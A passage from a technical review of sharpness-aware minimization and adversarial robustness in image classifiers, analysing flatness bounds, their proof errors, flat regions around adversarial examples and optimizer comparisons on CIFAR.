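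Superposition also complicates the account of Zhang and colleagues. In their model, each input is permanently robust or non-robust. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction relates to the decision boundary. Crawford and colleagues found something similar when they built a training set from the features of an AT network. A conventionally trained network that learned from this dataset had 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the AT network. Over 90% of successful attacks on it at 8/255 scored above 0.10, so non-robust features had apparently returned even though the data was chosen for its robust features.

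The simple linear model also cannot represent bugs, because every input feature in it predicts the label. It therefore rules out one of the two accounts by assumption and cannot be used to decide between them.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The existing results favour Crawford and colleagues' conclusion, mainly because SAM does not make higher-scoring attacks rarer and, unlike AT, does not change the minimum perturbation. Four more experiments could test this conclusion while relying less on transfer.

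The simplest test is to score attacks on SGD and SAM networks with one common ensemble that contains both kinds. If SAM's scores fell to the level of SGD's, the reported shift would come mostly from the choice of ensemble. If the shift remained, alignment among SAM networks could not fully explain it, although the smoothness of the attacked network might still contribute.

Relabelling can test what the attacks contain. Researchers could collect equal numbers of successful attacks on SGD and SAM networks at a budget of 1/255, give each image its target label, and train new networks on the two sets. If SAM networks have fewer model-specific weaknesses, attacks on them should contain more predictive patterns per image, so networks trained on the SAM set should do better on ordinary test images. If they did not, the higher scores would reflect better transfer rather than a change in what attackers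 exploit. Crawford and colleagues ran this kind of test on conventionally trained networks but did not report one for SAM.

A third experiment would look for bugs directly. The Nakkiran attack fools one network without changing the ensemble's prediction. Running it at increasing budgets would show how large an input change it needs to fool each kind of network. The required change should be clearly larger for SAM networks if SAM removes bugs, and about the same if SAM only shifts weight between features. Unlike the share of low scores under ordinary PGD, this measurement would not depend on which weakness the attack finds first.

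The last experiment would measure the robust feature weight in a real network. Each training image would carry two artificial patterns that both predict its label, one bold enough to survive an attack and one too faint to. In the test images, the two patterns would point to different classes. If Zhang and colleagues are right, networks should follow the bold pattern more often as ρ increases, and AT networks should follow it even more often. If Crawford and colleagues are right, SAM networks should follow the bold pattern only as often as SGD networks do, even where the SAM networks are more accurate under small attacks. The patterns would have to be equally easy to learn, because the results of Springer and colleagues suggest that SAM would otherwise favour the harder one, robust or not.

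## Why flatness protects only a small neighbourhood

On CIFAR-10, SAM's advantage over SGD is mostly gone once an attacker can change each pixel value by 3/255. Walter and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this limit from any method that works by flattening the loss. A flat loss surface at an image restricts how quickly the loss can rise as the image begins to change, but it does not determine how far away the decision boundary is or how the network behaves beyond it. They describe this as local but not global robustness in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

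Robustness usually means that the predicted label stays the same under every change within the attack budget ε. Walter and colleagues instead require that the loss rises by no more than a tolerance τ:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y)-\ell(x,\,y)\ \le\ \tau$$

They call this loss-change robustness. (The paper writes ε for the tolerance. Using τ keeps it apart from the attack budget.)

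The two definitions agree only for some values of the tolerance τ. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above ln 10, or 2.30, means the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so the network must predict another class. A loss below ln 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction. Between these values, the prediction could be right or wrong. Walter and colleagues suggest a tolerance above 2.30, which is high enough to establish that an attack has succeeded. To guarantee that every attack fails, the sum of the clean loss and the tolerance must stay below 0.69.

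### What relative sharpness measures

Walter and colleagues split the network into two parts. A feature extractor φ turns the image into a list of m numbers, and a last layer with weight matrix w turns those features into k class scores, z = wφ. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities ŷ. Relative sharpness is the squared norm of the last layer's weights times the trace of the loss Hessian for that layer:

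$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

For cross-entropy, the trace has a simple closed form. The loss is −ln ŷ_y, where y is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the score z_j is ŷ_j, minus 1 if j is the correct class. Differentiating again removes the constant 1, and the second derivative is ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j). Each weight w_ji multiplies the feature φ_i, so the second derivative with respect to that weight is ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j)φ_i². Adding these up over all the weights gives the trace, and therefore

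$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\;\|\phi\|^2$$

The middle factor measures the network's uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability, 0.5 when two classes are tied, and 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely. If the other two factors multiply to 100, relative sharpness is 50 when two classes are tied, about 2 when they split the probability 99% to 1%, and 0.02 when the split is 99.99% to 0.01%.

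The factor ‖φ‖² appears because a weight change affects the scores more when the features it multiplies are large. The factor ‖w‖² compensates for the arbitrary division of scale between layers. Making the features ten times smaller and the last layer's weights ten times larger leaves κ unchanged but reduces the trace by a factor of 100.

The formula for relative sharpness does not include the correct label y. If two networks have weights and features of the same size, one that assigns 99.99% probability to the wrong class therefore has the same relative sharpness as one that assigns 99.99% to the right class.

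Walter and colleagues measure curvature only in the last layer, which they justify by showing how curvature passes backwards through a network with ReLU activations. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the curvature of the loss within each layer comes from the softmax and the loss at the end. If the last layer's curvature is zero, the curvature within every earlier layer is zero too. The argument does not cover transformers, because attention adds curvature of its own.

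### From an input change to a limit on the loss

The proof converts a change to the image into a change to the last layer's weights, then uses curvature to bound its effect. It assumes that the features move by at most L times the distance the image moves, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, and that every image's feature vector has a length of at least r.

1. An image change of length ε moves the features by at most Lε. Walter and colleagues write the new features as φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation or reflection that points φ in the direction of the change. The number Δ is the size of the change relative to φ, and it is at most Lε/r.
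2. The last layer is linear, so the identity behind weight-input duality applies to it exactly: w(φ + ΔAφ) = (w + ΔwA)φ. The attack has the same effect as adding ΔwA to the weights.
3. A Taylor expansion around w splits the resulting loss increase into a gradient term, a curvature term and a remainder. The curvature term is at most Δ²κ/2, which is where relative sharpness enters.
4. The proof assumes that the weights are at a minimum and drops the gradient term. It limits the remainder to Δ³kmL³/24, assuming that every image has a length of at most 1.

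Replacing Δ with its largest value, Lε/r, gives the bound:

$$\ell(x+\delta,y)-\ell(x,y)\ \le\ \frac{L^2\varepsilon^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa\;+\;\frac{kmL^6\varepsilon^3}{24\,r^3}$$

Lower sharpness shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second. Even a perfectly flat last layer therefore has a limited guarantee. Setting κ to zero and the right-hand side equal to τ gives the largest radius that the bound can certify:

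$$\varepsilon_{\max}=\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{km}\right)^{1/3}$$

Consider a network with ten classes, 512 features and r = 1. With τ = 2.3, the radius levels off at 0.22 if L = 1 and at 0.0088 if L = 5. The stricter tolerance of 0.69 gives 0.148 and 0.0059. The table shows the radius at this tolerance for several values of κ, found by solving the cubic equation numerically:

| Relative sharpness κ | Radius, L = 1 | Radius, L = 5 |
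|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0049 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0058 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 0.0059 |
| 0 | 0.148 | 0.0059 |

With L = 1, reducing the sharpness κ from 1,000 to 100 nearly triples the radius, but reducing it from 10 to zero adds only about 5%. With L = 5, reducing κ from 1,000 to zero adds only 20%. Making the feature extractor smoother would help far more, since halving L quadruples the maximum radius. But Walter and colleagues note that forcing L to be small everywhere often lowers clean accuracy.

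The paper also gives an approximate formula in which the radius scales as κ^(−1/3). This formula comes from an algebraic error in solving the cubic equation. For large κ, the first term of the bound dominates and the radius is about (r/L)√(2τ/κ), so a fourfold reduction in sharpness doubles the radius.

These radii look larger than they are because the proof scales images to a length of at most 1. A CIFAR image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be as long as √3,072, or about 55. If the features move by at most 1 per unit of distance in ordinary pixel values, L is about 55 after scaling. With r = 1 and τ = 0.69, the maximum radius in ordinary pixel values is about 0.0027. That is less than one 8-bit step in a single pixel value, and about a fiftieth of the ℓ2 budget of 32/255 used to test SAM. Walter and colleagues say that they do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee, but it does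 show how the quantities interact.

### Rescaling the last layer

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues needed to change a network's sharpness without changing anything else. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then multiplied its last-layer weights by a number s between 0.25 and 50. A larger s makes the network more confident, and the confidence term in κ usually falls much faster than ‖w‖² grows.

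Multiplying the last layer's weights and any biases by the same positive constant rescales the scores without changing any decisions, so the smallest input change that flips a label stays the same. This rescaling can therefore change the measured flatness by any amount without making the network harder to fool.

An example with two classes shows what does change. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the other score, and suppose that an attack reduces it from 4 to −1. The loss at each point is ln(1 + e^(−s·margin)):

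| Margin at s = 1 | Loss, s = 0.5 | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 10.00 |

At the starting point, relative sharpness is about 40 trillion times lower with s = 10 than with s = 1. With s = 10, the loss stays almost at zero for most of the attack, but all three networks make their first mistake at the same point, where the margin reaches zero. Past that point, the loss of the flattest network rises fastest.

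The ResNet-18 behaved the same way. Walter and colleagues followed a deliberately weak ℓ2 attack of 25 steps of size 0.001, which left 90.3% of test images correctly classified. At s = 0.5, the loss on their example image rose steadily from the first step. At s = 50, it stayed almost constant until a "take-off point" and then jumped. They call the flat stretch before this point a basin.

Images with lower sharpness at the start had wider basins, a correlation that was strong on CIFAR-10 and less clear on CIFAR-100. The correlation compares images within one network, which all share the same ‖w‖, so it mostly reflects confidence and feature length. It is evidence that images the network is sure about tend to lie further from a decision boundary, but not that flattening the whole network moves the boundary away.

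Rescaling gave misleading results under a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The original network had 0% robust accuracy, but with s = 100 its measured robust accuracy was 93%, the same as its clean accuracy. This apparent gain was entirely due to gradient masking, since every adversarial example found on the original network also fooled the rescaled ones.

### Flat regions around adversarial examples

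Adversarial examples can lie in flat regions. Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness at each step of a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing to about 40. At that loss, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The closed form explains this pattern. As the attack approaches the decision boundary, the network's confidence falls and the middle factor grows. At the boundary, two classes are tied and sharpness is at or near its highest. Beyond it, confidence in the wrong class rises and the middle factor shrinks. Walter and colleagues call the regions where the network is confidently wrong the "uncanny valley". They also found the same rise and fall in sharpness in four earlier layers of a WideResNet-28-4.

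Walter, Adilova and colleagues first reported the effect in a 2024 preprint, *The Uncanny Valley*, where they measured it in four convolutional architectures. On CIFAR-10, sharpness began to fall around the third step of the attack in all four. On CIFAR-100, the unmodified test images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in a flat one. A single large step, as in FGSM, often stopped near the peak in sharpness. The preprint also tested three language models under an attack that searches for text to make them comply with harmful requests. Sharpness fell less in these models, and for Llama 2 the average stayed comparatively high.

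Relative sharpness measures curvature, so a surface that counts as "flat" can still be steep. In the two-class example with s = 1, a margin of −10 gives a loss of about 10. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is only 0.00005, but the loss still rises by almost exactly 1 for each further unit the margin falls. Walter and colleagues describe gradients in the valley as nearly vanishing, which is true if the loss uses the class the network predicts, but not if it uses the correct class. SAM's first-order penalty depends on the length of the gradient, so it would be large at such a point if the image appeared in training with its correct label.

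The results rule out using low curvature as a sign that a prediction is right, but it may be more useful as a warning that an image is adversarial. In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on relative sharpness separated clean CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the threshold, and such an attacker could probably avoid detection by stopping before reaching the flattest region.

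Adversarially trained networks show the same pattern further from the original image. In the 2024 experiments, Walter and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 12/255. Sharpness began to fall later in networks trained with larger budgets. For training budgets above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions through the last step. A 50-step attack at 24/255 moved them into flat regions as well.

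Under the closed form, an adversarially trained network stays uncertain for longer as the attack proceeds, and this uncertainty counts as sharpness. The later paper compares such a network with an ordinary ResNet-18. The adversarially trained network had basins about 20 times as wide, although its Hessian trace was similar and slightly higher (1.0 against 0.6). The factor of 20 is rough, because the attack on the adversarially trained network also covered a radius 20 times as large. Even so, the large difference in robustness did not require a flatter last layer.

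### Problems with the guarantee

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) confirms that relative sharpness, as Walter and colleagues compute it, is a valid upper bound on the curvature that matters in the proof, but the bound can be very loose. In a set of small transformers trained on modular addition, even the most favourable form of the formula gave values more than 100 times the exact curvature.

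Opazo objects mainly to step 4 of the proof, which drops the gradient term. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training set is zero, but the gradients of individual examples need not be. An attack on one image depends on that image's gradient. With cross-entropy and finite weights, this gradient is never exactly zero unless the features are zero.

A counterexample to the published bound needs only three training examples, all with the input x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, where the gradients of the three examples cancel. Moving the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. The bound allows an increase of at most 0.000011, less than 1/200 of the actual increase.

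The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. Using 2,048 test images and five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo moved each image's features in the direction of the loss gradient. For movements of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. At 0.1%, the gradient term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. This comparison leaves out the cubic remainder, which might make up the difference at some distances in a real network, but cannot at very small distances, where a linear term is always larger than a quadratic or cubic one.

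A second objection is that relative sharpness depends on how a network stores its weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but ‖w‖² can become arbitrarily large. To correct for this, Opazo subtracts the average of the class weights before measuring the norm. In five ordinary ResNets, the shift inflated the measure by only 10 to 12% at first, and weight decay gradually removed the excess. But a standard convention that sets one class's weights to zero doubles the measure on average.

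This second problem does not affect the shape of the curves along PGD attacks. The weights stay fixed during an attack, so ‖w‖² only multiplies each curve by a constant. Opazo did not test the flat regions around adversarial examples, and nothing in the paper contradicts their existence.

An independent check based on the rescaling experiment reveals another error, which Opazo's paper does not discuss. Increasing s drives both κ and the gradient term towards zero for every correctly classified image, while L, r, k and m stay the same. In the example with L = 1, the published formula would then guarantee a radius of 0.148 around every such image. This cannot be right, because an image may lie much closer than that to a decision boundary, and rescaling does not move the boundary.

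The mistake is in the remainder. The weight change in step 2 is ΔwA, which has length Δ‖w‖, but the remainder treats it as having length Δ. The third-order term therefore needs an extra factor of ‖w‖³, and the maximum radius becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\max}=\frac{r}{L^2\,\|w\|}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{km}\right)^{1/3}$$

With ‖w‖ = 3, the radius falls from 0.148 to 0.049. Flattening a network by enlarging its last layer now shrinks the guaranteed radius. The central conclusion of Walter and colleagues still holds, because the radius has a finite limit no matter how low the sharpness is.

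Opazo derives a replacement bound that keeps the gradient term. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between the weights of any two classes. Every feature change of length d then satisfies

$$\text{loss increase}\ \le\ \|g\|\,d+\frac{D^2}{8}\,d^2$$

This bound holds at any distance, whether or not the network is at a minimum. Dividing the resulting feature radius by L gives a radius for the image. When the gradient is close to zero, the feature radius is about √(8τ)/D, so multiplying the last layer by ten makes the radius ten times smaller, consistent with the corrected formula above. The bound is accurate only for small feature changes. For changes of 0.001%, it was typically 4% above the actual loss increase, but for changes of 1% it was 38 times too high.

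### What this implies for SAM

Walter and colleagues did not train any networks with SAM. They preferred rescaling because it gives exact control over sharpness, but this limits what their experiments can show about SAM, which changes the whole network during training.

SAM appears to flatten networks without making them more confident. In *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a PyramidNet, a large convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while with SAM the two nearly matched. They attribute this to SAM's uphill step, which lowers the probability of the correct class before SAM computes the update. Their analysis suggests that training at these shifted weights has an effect like rewarding less certain predictions.

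Lower confidence raises the middle factor of relative sharpness. A 90% to 10% split between two classes gives a value of 0.18, nine times the value for 99% to 1%. To lower κ on such an image, SAM would have to shrink the weights or features enough to compensate, but the limited evidence suggests that it tends to enlarge them. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) reports that SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue in every block of the networks it examined, although the norms of weights and activations mostly grew. Those networks had different architectures from the PyramidNet, so the two results cannot simply be combined. Measuring all three factors in matched SGD and SAM networks would show whether SAM lowers relative sharpness.

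Flattening the last layer directly does not match SAM's clean accuracy either. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. SAM reached about 80.5% validation accuracy late in training, against 76.7% for SGD. Penalizing the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the last layer's Hessian generally gave higher accuracy than SGD, but substantially lower accuracy than SAM. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

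SAM's effect on robustness also differs from that of rescaling. Rescaling can raise accuracy under PGD, but it should have almost no effect on accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 20 points at a small budget, so it must have moved some decision boundaries further from the test images. That requires a change in the features, in how smoothly they respond to the image, or in the directions of the last layer's weights. Relative sharpness at the original image does not measure any of these separately.

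## Whether flatness is the cause

SAM must have moved some decision boundaries, but flatter minima are not necessarily the reason. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, replacing Adam with SGD added nearly as much robustness as replacing SGD with SAM, even though neither Adam nor SGD perturbs the weights.

### Why SGD is more robust than Adam

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD with Adam and the similar optimizer RMSProp. They used seven image datasets. To isolate the optimizer, they switched off weight decay (the penalty on large weights), limited data augmentation to horizontal flips, and left out batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread. They later repeated the test with batch normalization. The table gives CIFAR-10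 accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, under attacks taken from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper:

| Training | Batch norm | Clean | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.2 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | 90.2 | 67.4 | 37.6 | 53.9 | 21.3 |
| Adam | no | 90.7 | 64.0 | 29.6 | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| RMSProp | no | 90.5 | 60.1 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 14.0 |
| SGD | yes | 92.2 | 64.8 | 27.9 | 48.6 | 9.1 |
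| Adam | yes | 93.4 | 56.5 | 16.0 | 37.7 | 3.8 |
| RMSProp | yes | 93.6 | 55.9 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 3.8 |

SGD is the most robust under every attack here, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. There are small exceptions elsewhere, such as on CIFAR-100 without batch normalization, where RMSProp scored 28.9% at the smallest ℓ2 budget and SGD scored 28.5%.

Ma and colleagues trace the difference to patterns that the training data barely contain. Natural images have little energy at high spatial frequencies, which correspond to fine, checkerboard-like detail. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images hardly affected accuracy on normal test images. Training therefore does little to determine how a network responds to those components. When the researchers added random noise in one frequency band at a time, noise in the lowest band hurt all three kinds of network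 about equally, while noise in higher bands generally did more damage to the Adam and RMSProp networks.

A linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose the prediction is w·x, the loss is half the squared error, and the model fits the data perfectly. An attack of length ε can change the prediction by at most ε‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\|w\|^2$$

Weights along directions that never occur in the data don't affect the training loss, but they add to ‖w‖. Gradient descent leaves these weights at their starting values because the gradient has no component in those directions. Ma and colleagues model Adam as sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the data lie only along (3, 1), every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), but its signs are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A sign descent step therefore has a component along the unused direction (1, −3)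 and changes the weight in that direction.

In the three-dimensional simulation, the true weights were 5, 10 and 0. Both methods reached almost zero clean loss, but the worst-case loss was 14.6% higher with sign descent, which implies that the unused weight had grown to about 4.3.

The same model is a counterexample to flatness as a general explanation of robustness. Its Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which does not depend on w, so the two solutions have the same curvature in every direction. Yet one is easier to attack. Relative sharpness would rank them correctly, but only because it multiplies the curvature by ‖w‖².

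### Lipschitz estimates for trained networks

Weight norm has no direct equivalent in a deep network, so Ma and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move per unit of input change. They multiplied the constants of the layers to get an upper bound for the whole network. The accuracies below are averages over Gaussian noise, an ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, an image counts as correct if the true class is among the top five predictions.

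| Dataset | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Bound, RMSProp | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.8 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 55.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SVHN | 22.7 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
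| Caltech101 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 | 71.4 | 55.0 | 53.2 |
| Imagenette | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

SGD has the lowest bound and the highest accuracy on all seven datasets, but a larger difference in the bound does not always mean a larger difference in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is only 4% above SGD's, but its accuracy is ten points lower. On CIFAR-10, RMSProp's bound is 32% above Adam's, and their accuracies differ by about one point.

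Part of the problem is that the bound ignores the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the others. Doubling all the output scores doubles the Lipschitz constant without moving a decision boundary. A better predictor would divide the margin by the sensitivity. The estimates also cover only networks without batch normalization, which cancels the scale of the weights in the layers before it. SGD's lead over Adam on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 still grows from 3.4 points without batch normalization to 10.9 with it, so the raw size of those weights is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

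### Could SAM work through weight norm?

Ma and colleagues note that Foret and colleagues' full objective for SAM penalizes the weight norm, which fits their own finding. But Zhang and colleagues give only one weight decay setting, 0.0005, for their image classification experiments. If they used it for both SGD and SAM, as their description implies, the penalty alone cannot explain the difference between the two methods.

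SAM also has no advantage over gradient descent in the linear regression model. SAM shifts the weights uphill along the gradient, and the gradient at the shifted point is still the covariance matrix times a vector. Its updates therefore have no component along the unused directions, so, like gradient descent, it leaves the weights in those directions at their initial values.

Weight norm could still matter by determining how much a given ρ achieves. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, study a linear classifier trained with a version of SAM that perturbs the weights separately for each example. For a label t of +1 or −1, the margin is t(w·x), and the worst weight change of length ρ lowers it by ρ‖x‖. In adversarial training, the worst input change of length ε lowers it by ε‖w‖. The two losses are

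$$\text{SAM:}\ \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(t\,w\cdot x-\rho\|x\|)}\big) \qquad \text{AT:}\ \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(t\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|)}\big)$$

SAM's handicap matches that of adversarial training with budget ε when ε = ρ‖x‖/‖w‖. With ρ = 0.1 and ‖x‖ = 10, SAM acts like adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 if ‖w‖ is 2, but only 0.05 if ‖w‖ is 20. A classifier can offset SAM's handicap by enlarging its weights, whereas the handicap in adversarial training grows with them. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing this way, so if this explanation is right, SAM's robustness gain should shrink when weight decay is removed. This would be easy to test by training with SGD and SAM at several decay strengths.

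### What ASAM normalizes

Comparing SAM with its variants might seem to be a way of testing flatness, since they seek it by different rules. Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures each weight's change relative to the size of that weight. Efficient SAM (ESAM) saves computation by perturbing a random part of the weights and using only part of each batch for the update. Zhang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10:

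| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 54.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
| ESAM, ρ = 0.3 | 95.2 | 53.1 | 48.2 |
| ESAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
| ESAM, ρ = 0.5 | 94.4 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| ASAM, ρ = 0.3 | 95.4 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
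| ASAM, ρ = 0.4 | 95.5 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| ASAM, ρ = 0.5 | 95.7 | 44.2 | 36.6 |

(The table uses the more reliable 47.8% for SAM at ρ = 0.3. The 58.4% at ρ = 0.5 remains doubtful.)

At ρ = 0.5, ASAM has the highest clean accuracy of any network here, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.2%, compared with 58.4% for SAM. Against StAdv, it is barely better than SGD. This looks like evidence that good generalization and robustness come from different properties of SAM. The comparison is misleading, though, because ρ means something different in each method:

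$$\text{SAM:}\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}\le\rho \qquad\qquad \text{ASAM:}\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_i/|w_i|)^2}\le\rho$$

In SAM, ρ is a distance, but in ASAM it is a relative change, so ASAM can move large weights further than small ones. In the earlier two-weight example of a SAM step, the weights are (3, 1), the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ = 0.5. SAM shifts the weights by (0.3, 0.4), and ASAM shifts them by about (1.37, 0.20), a distance of 1.39. If the weights were a hundred times smaller and the gradient pointed the same way, SAM would still move them 0.5, but ASAM would move them 0.014.

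ASAM moves the weights by at most ρ times the largest weight. In a network whose largest weight is 0.2, ASAM at ρ = 0.5 moves them at most 0.1, no further than SAM at ρ = 0.1. SAM at that setting scored 43.6% under AutoAttack, close to ASAM's 44.2%. ASAM may therefore have the same effect as SAM with a smaller perturbation. Matching the methods by clean accuracy doesn't rule this out, because SAM's clean accuracy is the same at ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3. A fair test would increase ASAM's ρ well beyond 0.5 and report how far each method moved the weights.

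ESAM's accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changes between ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues did not report the sharpness of any network in this comparison, so the results cannot show whether the more robust networks were flatter.

### Explanations that do not depend on flat minima

Baek and colleagues separated SAM's effect into two parts. The gradient for one example is the product of an error term, which is large when the network is wrong, and the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its weights. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels corrupted. The best test accuracy was 52.5% with SGD, 69.5% with SAM, 69.2% with SAM's perturbation applied only to the Jacobian, and 54.1% with it applied only to the error term.

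For a two-layer linear network with output v·Wx, they show that the Jacobian part acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the last layer v and of the hidden activations Wx. This bears on attacks because the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀv. But the distance from x to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|v\cdot Wx|}{\|W^{\top}v\|}$$

and halving v halves both the top and the bottom. Smaller norms therefore lower confidence without, by themselves, making the network harder to fool. They would have to change the direction of Wᵀv as well.

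Whether SAM generally shrinks these norms is also uncertain. They fell in Baek and colleagues' ResNet-18, but weight and activation norms mostly grew in the earlier study of vision transformers. The studies may not conflict, because Baek and colleagues perturbed the weights separately for each example and replaced batch normalization with layer normalization.

It is easier to see how fitting less noise could make a network robust than how flatness could. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, analyse artificial images in which one patch carries a signal that identifies the class and the others contain random noise. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained with SGD fits the noise harmfully unless the signal's strength grows with the fourth root of the patch dimension. With SAM, a roughly constant strength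 is enough to avoid this. Their proof does not use the Hessian, because the loss of a ReLU network has kinks where second derivatives do not exist.

They measure test error on clean data, but their description of the filters also suggests how SAM could make attacks harder. Each filter is a sum of its starting value, a signal component and components copied from the noise in training images. If a filter has a signal component of length 1 and a perpendicular noise component of length 1, the noise adds nothing to its response to the signal but lengthens the filter from 1 to 1.41. The smallest input change that cancels the response then shrinks from 1 to 0.71. By leaving out the noise component, SAM could improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. This is not quite the same as removing adversarial bugs, because networks trained on the same images might memorize the same noise.

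Springer and colleagues found that SAM makes networks use features more evenly, which could help in a similar way. Suppose a linear classifier can use four equally informative features in separate pixels. If it spreads its weight over all four instead of relying on one, its score stays the same but the ℓ2 length of the input gradient halves, which doubles the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. The sum of the gradient's absolute values doesn't change, so resistance to ℓ∞ attacks doesn't improve. But SAM's gain under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.4 was slightly larger in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. Features in real images overlap, which weakens the prediction, but balance is still unlikely to be the main cause.

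Lower confidence cannot be a direct cause because it cannot move a boundary, but it might have an indirect effect through training. Baek and colleagues point out that limiting the size of the outputs keeps the loss of correctly classified examples above zero, so those examples continue to influence the weights. It is not yet known whether that influence pushes boundaries away from the images.

### A comparison that would isolate flatness

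Better clean accuracy explains almost none of SAM's robustness gain on CIFAR-10, but the SGD and SAM networks may still differ in weight norm, confidence and sharpness.

In Yoo and Yoon's Tiny ImageNet experiments, augmentation flattened the minimum but reduced robustness, which suggests that flatness alone is not enough to make a model robust. But augmentation also changes the training images, so it could have harmed robustness in other ways and hidden a benefit from flatness.

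*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is the closest recent work to a controlled test. It compares ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers trained with and without SAM, weight decay and augmentation, using ten random seeds. For each seed, all training methods used the same initial weights and data order. The regularized networks, including those trained with SAM, often ended in *sharper* minima than the baseline, even when they were more accurate on corrupted images. One of the sharpness measures, relative flatness, depends on confidence, so SAM's lower confidence may account for some of this. The study did not match the networks on confidence or weight norm, and it measured robustness to corruptions rather than attacks.

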